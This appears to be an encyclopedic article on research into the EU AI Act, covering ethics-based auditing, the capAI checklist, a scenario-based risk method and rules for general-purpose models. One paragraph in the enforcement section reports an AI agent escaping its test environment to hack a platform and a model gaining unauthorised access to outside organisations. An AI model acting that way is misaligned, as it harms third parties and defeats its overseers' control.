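# Yale Digital Ethics Center research on the EU AI Act and AI liability

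## Ethics-based auditing and the capAI procedure at Oxford, 2021 to 2022

The Digital Ethics Center at Yale University studies the ethics and governance of digital technology. The philosopher Luciano Floridi founded it in 2023, after moving from the University of Oxford. Some of the work on EU law that people now associate with the Center predates it. Researchers at two Oxford departments did the auditing research of 2021 and 2022: Floridi, Mariarosaria Taddeo and the doctoral student Jakob Mökander at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Matthias Holweg, Javier Amaya and Yuni Wen at the Saïd Business School. The legal scholar Claudio Novelli began the later work on risk at the University of Bologna, where Floridi also holds a post. Yale's name appears on the papers from 2024 onwards, usually next to Bologna's. The preprint server SSRN now lists Floridi under Yale even for the Oxford work of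 2022, which can mislead readers about where it was done.

### The AI Act and its timetable

This research centres on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk, with stricter duties at higher levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Companies may sell high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, only if the systems meet a list of requirements. The third level carries disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The remaining systems, which are the majority, face almost no duties.

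Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current definitions. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses the system professionally. A software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applications is a deployer. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

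Before selling the system, the provider must also show that it meets these requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. Under "internal control", the provider checks its own work and signs a declaration. Alternatively, a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a member state, examines the provider's quality management and documentation. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, map which route applies to which system. Providers of hiring, education and law enforcement systems use internal control. Providers of biometric systems may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that bring a legal presumption of compliance) or the Commission's common specifications. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure.

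The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026 for systems such as hiring tools and a year later for AI in products, but the European Union postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026, Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

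| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring |
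| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The official reason for the delay is that standards and national authorities were not ready. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. That is close to the truth for hiring tools, although the Omnibus did add a ban and move machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime into its own sector law.

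The delay's effects will also last beyond the new deadline. The European Union has clarified that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A firm that puts its CV-sorter on the market in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers without a conformity assessment until it changes the design significantly.

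### What ethics-based auditing is

Before the Commission published its draft, Floridi's group was already working on how to check AI systems. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021), Mökander, Jessica Morley, Taddeo and Floridi defined ethics-based auditing as a structured process in which an auditor compares the present or past behaviour of an organisation or a single system with relevant principles or norms. "Ethics-based" refers to the standard used in the audit, not to the auditor's own conduct or to whether it was good to build a system that passes.

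The auditor can be a public authority, a contractor, an industry association or a special unit inside a large company. In this account, the auditor must work independently of the people who run what is being audited. The baseline must also be set beforehand, since the aim is to show adherence to it, which publishing a code of conduct doesn't do.

Mökander and colleagues claimed fairly modest benefits for ethics-based auditing. It could make procedures more regular, increase transparency, and help organisations back up what they say about their systems. They also discussed its constraints at length. Some are conceptual, since people who agree on "fairness" as a principle may disagree about what it requires, and an audit can't settle that. Others are technical, because software that changes every few weeks may no longer match what the auditor saw. Economic and institutional constraints include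 the cost of audits and the auditor's dependence on the company for access. They concluded that auditing should be one part of a wider approach to governance.

Mökander and Floridi then spent twelve months observing the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing* (2022) reports that the main difficulties were familiar problems of managing a large firm: applying the same standard across a decentralised organisation, deciding what the audit should cover, communicating and managing change inside the company, and measuring outcomes. Earlier research had concentrated on metrics and visualisation techniques.

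The difficulty of measuring results matters more than the others. A large, willing company had trouble measuring what its audit achieved, even with researchers observing, so the study can't show whether the audit made any AI system fairer or safer. It is a careful account of one firm, with no comparison group. It supports the claim that a big company can carry out such an audit, and it usefully identifies where the work is likely to be difficult.

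A third paper, *Conformity Assessments and Post-Market Monitoring* (2022), connected this work to the law. Mökander, Maria Axente, Federico Casolari and Floridi interpreted the draft AI Act as, in effect, a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system. Conformity assessment would be the audit before sale, and the provider's duty to monitor the system afterwards would be the continuing audit. They identified seven points where lawmakers should amend or clarify the draft. In particular, they argued that it needed to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and strengthen the safeguards around companies' self-assessments.

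### capAI, step by step

capAI was the Oxford group's attempt to supply the verifiable criteria. The draft Act required providers to assess themselves but gave little guidance on how to do it. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, offered a ready-made procedure, which they released in March 2022 and last revised on SSRN that July. It has been popular, with more than 24,000 downloads. They meant it mainly for providers of high-risk systems, though they recommended it as good practice for low-risk systems as well.

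The capAI procedure produces three documents for different readers. The internal review protocol is a checklist of forty items with supporting evidence. It stays inside the company, although the company may have to disclose it in a business contract or a lawsuit. The summary datasheet goes into the EU's public database of high-risk systems and contains what the draft Act required for registration, such as the provider's contact details, the system's purpose and the countries where it is on sale. The external scorecard is voluntary. It tells customers and the public about the system's purpose, the values behind it, its data and who is responsible for it, and Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score. A rejected job applicant could read the datasheet and perhaps the scorecard, but neither template has a field for how well the system performs on women or older applicants.

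The forty items follow five stages in the life of a system: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement.

The design stage has nine items. The top manager responsible for AI confirms that the company has defined its values, published them and made someone responsible for them. The project manager then writes down what the tool is for, assesses it against those values, sets performance criteria and estimates the environmental impact. The most important decision is what the tool should predict. Floridi and colleagues warn against predicting something convenient in place of what the user needs to know. Their example is a tool for bail decisions that predicts arrest when the court needs to know the risk of a serious offence. The equivalent mistake in hiring is to predict who would have got the job in the past, when the employer wants to know who would do it well.

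When one outcome is rare, capAI recommends precision and recall as performance criteria because accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects everybody is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90%. If the tool instead shortlists 80 people and 60 of them are suitable, its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Its accuracy is 94%, even though it rejected 40 of the 100 suitable applicants.

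capAI also lists measures of fairness. A tool satisfies demographic parity if it shortlists the same share of each group. It satisfies equalised odds if it shortlists suitable people at the same rate in every group, and unsuitable people at the same rate too. When the share of suitable applicants differs between groups, no tool can do both, unless it is useless and picks suitable and unsuitable people equally often. Somebody has to choose. capAI leaves the choice to the company and advises it to take target values from industry benchmarks.

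The development stage has eleven items. The project manager documents the training data, checks whether they are representative and accurate, reviews compliance with data protection law, records where the model came from and assesses its fairness, explainability and robustness. A data scientist records the model's settings and training results. The evaluation stage has eleven more items. The team tests the tool on applications that were not used in training, including unusual ones, and compares results across protected attributes such as sex and age. The team also looks for patterns of failure, such as lower scores for people with gaps in their CVs, and deals with them before release. A pilot with a few employers would be sensible at this point.

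The operation stage has seven items. The product owner sets up a complaints process and plans for drift, because CVs change (many applicants now write them with AI). Updates also need monitoring because an unplanned change that affects compliance, or that alters the tool's intended purpose, is a "substantial modification" under the Act, and the provider must then repeat the conformity assessment. The two items for retirement cover the risks of switching the tool off, including what happens to the applicants' data.

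### Can a company assess itself?

In their abstract, Floridi and colleagues promise an assessment that is "independent, comparable, quantifiable, and accountable". Independence is the weak point, because their own account of auditing requires the auditor to be separate from the people being audited, and the checklist does not provide that separation. The project manager, who leads development, answers fifteen of the forty items, the product owner twelve, the top manager seven and the data scientist six. No item goes to an internal auditor or to anyone else whose job is to challenge them.

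The content of the items makes this worse. In many of them, the company confirms that something exists, such as a validation strategy, a list of risks or a set of performance criteria. In a later item, the company confirms that the model meets those criteria, which the company itself set. No item deals specifically with human oversight or cybersecurity, although the draft Act already required both.

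The procedure still has some value, because a team that has to write down how its tool treats women and men will sometimes find a problem it would have missed. The written record can also be used in court, which gives the company some reason to be honest. capAI seems credible as internal quality control for a firm that wants to do well, but it gives outsiders little reassurance unless somebody independent can read the internal protocol. The Oxford group had itself asked lawmakers for stronger safeguards on this kind of check.

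Sending every system to an outside assessor might not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German Accreditation Body, note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors under contract to the providers they assess. They also argue that the existing procedures for assessing products were a poor basis for sorting AI by risk. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product already needs third-party assessment, whatever new dangers the AI brings.

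There is little evidence of how capAI works in practice. The Oxford team announced that it would validate capAI with firms, but no results seem to have been published. The most detailed trial by outsiders is *CompAI* (Van Schaik, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. Van Schaik turned the procedure into open-source software that guides users through the checklist and produces all three documents, then showed it to professionals from two companies, DEUS and BUKO. They rated it as highly useful, but thought it should speed up the review protocol and require less detailed knowledge of the AI Act. The second request matters because capAI was supposed to spare companies some of that legal work. The thesis covers only what a few professionals thought of the tool, and nobody appears to have tested whether capAI catches faulty systems.

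### What no longer matches the law

In *capAI* the team promised regular updates as the proposed law changed, but the version on SSRN still dates from July 2022, two years before the final Act, and parts of it are now wrong. It defines AI by the draft's list of techniques, which included ordinary statistical methods. The final definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, so some software that *capAI* counts as AI may fall outside the law. *capAI* also gives the maximum fine as €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whereas the Act allows up to €35 million or 7% for banned practices and less for other breaches.

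A more serious gap is that capAI has no step for applying the final Act's exemption from high-risk status. The draft treated every system on its list of sensitive uses as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks candidates would not, because systems that profile people always count as high-risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, must document that decision before sale and must still register the system, though the Omnibus has shortened the registration form. capAI's guidance on which systems are high-risk was already inconsistent. One chapter describes them as probably the majority of AI systems, while another reports the Commission's view that most systems are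 low-risk.

capAI also assumes a company that trains its own model. Many hiring tools now run on a general-purpose AI model from another firm, and their makers may know little about its training data. The final Act has separate duties for the suppliers of such models, which the 2021 draft lacked. It gives employers more to do as well, such as telling workers before using a high-risk system on them, and a checklist for providers doesn't cover that.

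capAI's central assumption was that providers would assess themselves, and a company that sells hiring software will still do so when the rules start to apply in December 2027. Most of capAI's questions about data, testing and monitoring will still be worth answering, but the answers carry no special legal weight. A provider can be presumed to comply only if it follows harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. According to the European Parliament, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

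## A scenario-based method for assessing AI risk, 2023 to 2025

capAI starts from a system that the law already treats as high-risk. Claudio Novelli and his co-authors asked an earlier question, which is whether the law sorts systems correctly in the first place. In 2023 Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the draft AI Act fixed a system's risk level mainly by its field of use. Two hiring tools land in the same category because both are hiring tools, even if one employer checks every rejection and another checks none. The rules may then be needlessly strict for the careful employer and too soft for the careless one.

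In the revised version, *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) also criticise the Act for treating fundamental rights like technical standards, which a product either meets or fails. Rights often conflict. A restriction that protects privacy can make policing harder, for example, and lawmakers settled such conflicts in advance for whole fields. Novelli and colleagues would instead assign the Act's four risk levels to risk scenarios, which describe concrete uses. The same system could then be banned in one setting and face almost no duties in another.

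### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

The model comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. It treats risk as the product of three "determinants". Hazard is the source of possible harm, such as a flood. Exposure covers the people and property in the flood's path, and vulnerability covers whatever makes them easier to harm, such as poverty or missing flood defences. In 2021 climate researchers led by Nicholas Simpson added a fourth determinant, response, which covers the measures already in place against the risk. They also broke each determinant down into individual components, or "drivers".

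Novelli and colleagues apply the method to software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazard drivers include opaque workings, outdated training data and the possibility that the tool doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Defendants are exposed, and so are legal values such as equality, the right to a defence and the principle of criminal culpability. Some defendants are more vulnerable because of their ethnicity, poverty or poor education, or because judges and lawyers can't interpret the tool's output. Responses include data-quality rules, human oversight and a ban on using postcodes, which can reveal a person's ethnic or social background.

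Drivers can interact in several ways. In an aggregate interaction they arise independently and add up, as when a border system damages both asylum seekers' privacy and their right to asylum. In a compounding interaction they have a particular effect because they occur together. Biased data do more damage in an opaque tool, for example, because nobody can see the bias and correct it. In a cascading interaction one driver sets off others, as when a system that wrongly denies people access to education also harms equality and, eventually, democratic legitimacy.

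The model also includes risks from outside the system. If a wrong prediction keeps someone in prison too long, the developer or the court may face a lawsuit, and the fear of lawsuits may deter investors. Regulation brings "ancillary" risks too, since a ban gives up the tool's benefits and whatever replaces it may be worse. This part of the model is confusing because the harm a ban could do is a reason to choose a lighter category, yet Novelli and colleagues add it to the overall risk, and a higher risk would seem to call for a stricter category.

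### From likelihood and severity to a category

The assessor then judges likelihood from the hazards and the responses to them, and severity from the hazards, what is exposed and how vulnerable it is. A matrix converts these two judgements into one of the Act's four risk categories.

| Severity of harm | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
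| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Novelli and colleagues give no rule for converting the drivers into a percentage. They also don't say whether the likelihood refers to one decision, a year of use or the whole life of the system, a choice that can greatly change the answer. If a tool wrongly keeps one defendant in a hundred in prison, the likelihood of harm is 1% per decision and close to 100% over a year in a busy court.

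Some of the cells are hard to accept. For example, a serious harm with a 15% likelihood counts as minimal risk, the same category as spam filters. Novelli and colleagues concede that other people might draw the boundaries differently, such as by calling a moderate harm with a 20–40% likelihood high-risk.

### The weight formula

The matrix gives only a provisional category. The next step is to ask whether the restrictions that come with that category are justified, and for this Novelli and colleagues use a proportionality test from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. A restriction has to be suitable, which means that it promotes at least one of the values at stake. It has to be necessary, so there must be no equally suitable alternative that does less damage. Finally, the more it harms one value, the more important the other value must be. Alexy expressed this last condition as a formula,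 which the paper simplifies to:

W = (Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy)

Here x is the value the AI system serves, such as public safety, and y is the competing value the restriction protects, such as privacy.

- Ix is the degree to which the restrictions of a risk category interfere with x.
- Wx is the abstract weight of x, meaning its importance apart from the particular case.
- Cy is the concrete importance of protecting y in this scenario.
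- Wy is the abstract weight of y.
- W, the result, is the concrete weight of x compared with y.

Each input gets a score of 1, 2, 4 or 16. For Ix, the scores stand for the minimal, limited, high and unacceptable categories. For Cy, they stand for light, moderate, severe and major importance. The abstract weights use the same numbers. Novelli and colleagues accept a category if the result lies between 1 and 4.

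In Alexy's theory, a result above 1 means that the restricted value outweighs the protected one, so the restriction should not stand. Novelli and colleagues nevertheless allow results up to 4, drawing on UK safety law, which requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". On the usual reading, a company must keep reducing a risk until the extra sacrifice is "grossly disproportionate" to the extra safety, so the sacrifice may exceed the benefit to some extent. Novelli and colleagues take a result below 1 as a sign that the risk category is too lenient.

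They call this range reasonable but do not derive it. The comparison with UK law is also loose, because the UK standard weighs the cost of a measure against the amount of risk it removes. The formula includes the size of the risk, through Cy, but not how much of it the restriction would remove. It is also unclear whether EU law accepts the UK standard. The European Commission once sued the United Kingdom over a version of it in workplace safety law, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case without deciding whether the standard was compatible with the EU directive.

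### The reoffending example

In the paper's worked example, the matrix puts a tool for predicting reoffending in the unacceptable category, which means a ban. The tool serves safety, which has an abstract weight of 4, and the ban scores 16 for interference. The competing value, criminal culpability, has an abstract weight of 4 and a concrete importance of 4.

(16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 64 / 16 = 4

The ban narrowly passes. If the assessor lowers either score in the denominator from 4 to 2, the result is 64 / 8 = 8 and the ban fails. The verdict can therefore depend on whether one person calls an interest "severe" or "moderate", and the method has no way to settle disagreements about that.

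The example also puts the interference score of 16 in the "high-risk" category, though the scale assigns 16 to "unacceptable". It starts with safety as the restricted value but then measures the interference with legal certainty. Two other illustrations use a score of 8, which is not on the scale. The same 8 appears in Novelli and colleagues' 2023 preprint and remained after the revision.

The slips are easy to correct, but working through the whole scale turns up a more serious problem. If the two abstract weights are equal, as in the example, they cancel out and the possible results are these:

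| Importance of the protected value | Ban (16) | High-risk (4) | Limited (2) | Minimal (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major (16) | 1, passes | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Severe (4) | 4, passes | 1, passes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Moderate (2) | 8 | 2, passes | 1, passes | 1/2 |
| Light (1) | 16 | 4, passes | 2, passes | 1, passes |

The formula identifies a single category only when the protected value has major importance. In the reoffending example, both banning the tool and allowing it under the high-risk rules satisfy the formula, so it doesn't settle the choice that matters most to courts, developers and defendants. Alexy's necessity condition might settle it by favouring the less intrusive option, but Novelli and colleagues do not apply that condition in the example.

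Lawmakers took a different approach in the final Act, which bans predictions of criminal behaviour based solely on profiling or personality traits and treats other law enforcement tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk.

### Objections and replies

Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can assign compulsory numbers to fundamental rights in advance, and that attempts to rank the EU's values have failed. But they argue that the numbers mainly add clarity and that an assessor could compare options without them, for instance by looking for one that is better for some values and worse for none. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can choose rationally between things that share no common measure. This is a fair defence of balancing rights case by case, but it doesn't justify the range of 1 to 4, because without numbers an assessor has no quotient to compare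 with that range.

Another objection is that scenario-based assessment would burden firms. A list of fields is crude, but a company can read it and tell roughly how its system will be classified. Novelli and colleagues admit that scenarios could complicate the Act's procedures and deter investment in the short run. They suggest that the Commission name the main risk drivers for each field, that software automate part of the work, and that a few companies with less risky systems go first. They expect more accurate categories to save more than the assessments cost in the long run, which is possible, but they offer no cost estimates.

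Enforcement might also become uneven, because national authorities would judge the individual scenarios. Novelli and colleagues reply that the Commission would set the drivers, the outside risks and the abstract weights, and that the Court of Justice would make the final decision. But they also point to systematic backsliding on fundamental rights in some EU countries, so the problem is more serious than their reply suggests. A government that wanted a surveillance tool could use the official weights and still score its scenario generously.

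All these objections would be easier to judge if somebody had tried the method. The reoffending case is hypothetical, and neither version of the paper reports testing the method on a real system or checking whether two assessors would reach the same scores. The model of hazards, exposure, vulnerability and response is useful as a list of questions, but the formula is much less convincing because it makes a series of contestable judgements look like a calculation.

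### The three proposed uses and the final Act

In the 2023 preprint, public authorities were to build the scenarios. The 2024 paper keeps this use of the method and adds two for companies, which Novelli and colleagues consider more practicable.

The public use was the most ambitious, since it would have applied all four risk levels to every listed system, scenario by scenario. The EU did not do this. The final Act still sorts systems largely by product type and field of use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain the sorting with practical examples, which at least brings concrete uses into the discussion. The guidelines are not law, but market surveillance authorities will start from them, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.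 The guide also reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026.

Novelli and colleagues first proposed that companies use the method to show that a listed system poses no significant risk. They worked from a parliamentary draft of May 2023 that defined significance by severity, intensity, likelihood, duration and the people affected, and the method fits that definition well. But the exemption in Article 6(3) of the final Act depends mostly on what the system does. It covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work. A low score for likelihood and severity would not be enough to qualify. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, which rules out a typical tool for predicting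 reoffending. Novelli and colleagues also wanted to allow this kind of review for banned systems, but the final Act has no procedure for it.

Companies could also use the method in the risk management system that Article 9 requires for high-risk systems. This use fits the method best, because the Act requires an analysis of known and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, without prescribing how to do it. But Novelli and colleagues assign this duty to deployers, while the final Act assigns it to providers. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a deployer may take on a provider's duties if it modifies or rebrands a high-risk system. An employer that only uses a hiring tool as sold does not take on those duties.

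The mistake affects how the method would work in practice because the provider has to do the analysis, while the deployer knows who will be exposed, how vulnerable they are and what safeguards exist on site. A provider would have to guess at its customers' scenarios or ask for them. Deployers could make better use of the model in the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act separately requires of public bodies and some private deployers. Novelli and colleagues mention this possibility in passing.

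### Sandboxes as a place to revise the category

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The idea came from British financial regulation in 2016, and the AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or take part in one. *Getting Regulatory Sandboxes Right*, a 2025 PhilArchive preprint by Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, examines how these sandboxes should work. EUSAiR, an EU-funded project on AI sandboxes, supported the research.

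A company in a sandbox does not yet have to meet all the high-risk requirements. If it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it pays no fines under the Act, though it remains liable for harm to third parties. It may also reuse personal data, including health data, to develop certain systems in the public interest. Novelli and colleagues regard these relaxations as essential to a sandbox. Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes, of the Brussels research group LSTS, argue instead that sandboxes centre on legal guidance, while the Act's separate rules on real-world testing remove regulatory barriers.

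Novelli and colleagues divide the sandbox process into pre-testing, testing and post-testing. Before testing, the authority decides whom to admit. The Act leaves the entry criteria to the Commission, so they look at existing sandboxes, where the most common criteria are innovativeness, public benefit and maturity. Financial sandboxes often require something truly new. They think this would suit AI badly, because a system can be useful without being revolutionary, such as one that improves a shop's demand forecasts by 15%. They expect authorities to look mainly for projects that face real legal uncertainty about how to comply. The project must also be mature enough to test. Early-stage projects would mostly get advice, while those close to market would face strict compliance checks.

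The risk category can change during testing. The company and the authority agree on a provisional category in the sandbox plan, revise it based on the results and record the outcome in the exit report. Novelli and colleagues want authorities to train for this and to keep conditions realistic, for example by gradually bringing back normal rules and simulating audits. They warn that a system may need to be reassessed once it is on the market.

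This partly answers the 2023 objection, since a system's category would depend partly on how it behaves. The effect is limited, however, because a tool that ranks job applicants stays on the Act's high-risk list however well it performs in a sandbox. Testing can mainly correct a mistaken classification or support a claim to the Article 6(3) exemption. Novelli and colleagues also do not include the weight formula in the sandbox, although supervised tests would have been a good opportunity to try it.

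A company leaves the sandbox when it has met its objectives or gives up, and the authority can end the test if serious risks remain. The exit report can then serve as evidence in a conformity assessment. Novelli and colleagues worry about a "cliff edge", where a firm suddenly faces all the rules that the sandbox had relaxed. The Act provides for speeding up conformity assessment only "to a reasonable extent", a phrase they find too vague. They propose clear graduation criteria, checks for biased results, and conditional market access for systems that do well in real-world tests. They also worry that countries will compete for companies by offering lax supervision, and suggest that any special exemption expire unless an evaluation justifies renewing it.

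Marcelin (2026) uses the paper's three phases to explain sandbox design in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, and repeats the paper's advice that early and late entrants need different support. This shows that people who inform legislators have read the paper, but a short briefing is weak evidence that the paper influenced the rules.

There has been little practice to learn from. Spain opened its sandbox in 2025 with twelve high-risk systems, and Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which sixteen member states had announced no plans. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one country had a working sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to move the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. It also reports that firms in the British financial sandbox raised more capital than comparable firms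 outside it, but this does not show that their products were safer.

The new sandbox deadline falls only four months before the high-risk rules for listed uses start to apply, and tests in existing sandboxes usually last between three months and three years. If a country waited until the deadline to open its sandbox, many companies there would still be testing when the rules began to apply.

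## Generative AI in EU law and its supervision, 2024 to 2026

The scenario method needs a concrete use to assess, and a general-purpose AI model doesn't have one. The same language model can rank job applicants, summarise court files or help somebody write malware. *Generative AI in EU law*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), examines how well EU law handles such models. It covers liability, personal data, copyright and cybersecurity, and finds the EU poorly prepared in all of them. A first version was posted in January 2024, months before the final AI Act, and the published text still gets some of the Act's details wrong.

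### Three groups of models and the 10^25 threshold

The Act's duties for model providers depend on how a company releases its model and how dangerous the model might be.

| Model | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Standard | Write technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Openly licensed | Adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
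| Systemic risk, open or not | Everything required for a standard model, plus test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |

Novelli and colleagues write that openly licensed models need only technical documentation, but the final Act exempts providers of these models from the documentation duty and keeps the other two duties.

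Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act presumes it when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about:

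6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

That is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, although users might struggle to tell the two models apart.

Novelli and colleagues think models trained with 10^23 or 10^24 operations can be equally risky, and name GPT-3 and Google's Bard as examples. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models. Computing power doesn't measure how well the developer trained the model, how several models might interact and fail together, or where people use them. In recruitment, for example, a model that helps screen CVs may do less damage than one that conducts interviews on its own.

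The point about smaller models is the strongest of these, but the comparison with GPT-3 needs evidence that the paper doesn't give. A weak model can spread bias and falsehoods about as well as a strong one, but it is much worse at breaking into computers, the kind of harm the extra duties are meant for. The Act also deals with context of use elsewhere, in its list of high-risk uses.

A simple numerical threshold also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's total training compute before training starts, so the duties can begin before anyone is harmed. A regulator can check the figure without first agreeing with the company on how to measure danger. The threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can contest, and the Commission can change the number or classify a smaller model as systemic. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the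 AI Act*, expect rich companies to contest the presumption to delay the stricter rules, much as Amazon and Zalando disputed their classification as very large online platforms.

The threshold of 10^25 training operations is defensible as a first filter, but it is a poor measure of danger and will get worse as small models improve. The Commission has also set a lower threshold. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

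### The Code of Practice and the first enforcement

The duties for models have applied since August 2025. A month earlier, the Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews (2025) reported that companies that don't sign can expect more scrutiny. They may comply in some other way, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them to cover the same three chapters.

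The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also recall a model, as its spokesperson said in September, quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

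The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. They went to more than thirty providers and concerned the safety of advanced models in some cases and copyright and transparency in others, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

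Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. One difficulty is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but didn't is hard to classify as either. The first serious dispute about these rules is therefore about when a provider's duties begin, which a better threshold than 10^25 would not resolve.

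### Personal data: from consent to a new exemption

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, including copying and storing it. It applies to American companies that offer their services in the EU, and covers training done before a model's release. Novelli and colleagues ask what legal basis a company could have for training on text from the web, which contains many people's names, opinions and life stories.

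Developers of general-purpose models can't rely on consent to collect personal data. They can't know in advance whose data they will collect, and asking millions of strangers would cost far too much. Valid consent must also be specific and informed, and nobody can tell those people what users will eventually do with the model.

The remaining legal basis for using personal data is "legitimate interests". The developer must have such an interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The outcome depends on the case. Social benefit, encryption, pseudonyms and openness about the process all count in the developer's favour. It also helps if people could reasonably expect this use of their data, but someone who posted on a forum in 2012 could hardly have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot. Novelli and colleagues think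 that a narrow model can often meet the test, because training it usually reveals nothing new about anyone. Generative models are harder to defend because they sometimes memorise and repeat personal details, and attackers can reconstruct other details.

The GDPR has a stricter rule for sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits processing data on health, religion, ethnic origin and similar matters unless a specific exception applies. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers any data whose processing can reveal such information, even indirectly. A record of frequent visits to a cancer forum could therefore be health data, whatever the company's purpose in processing it.

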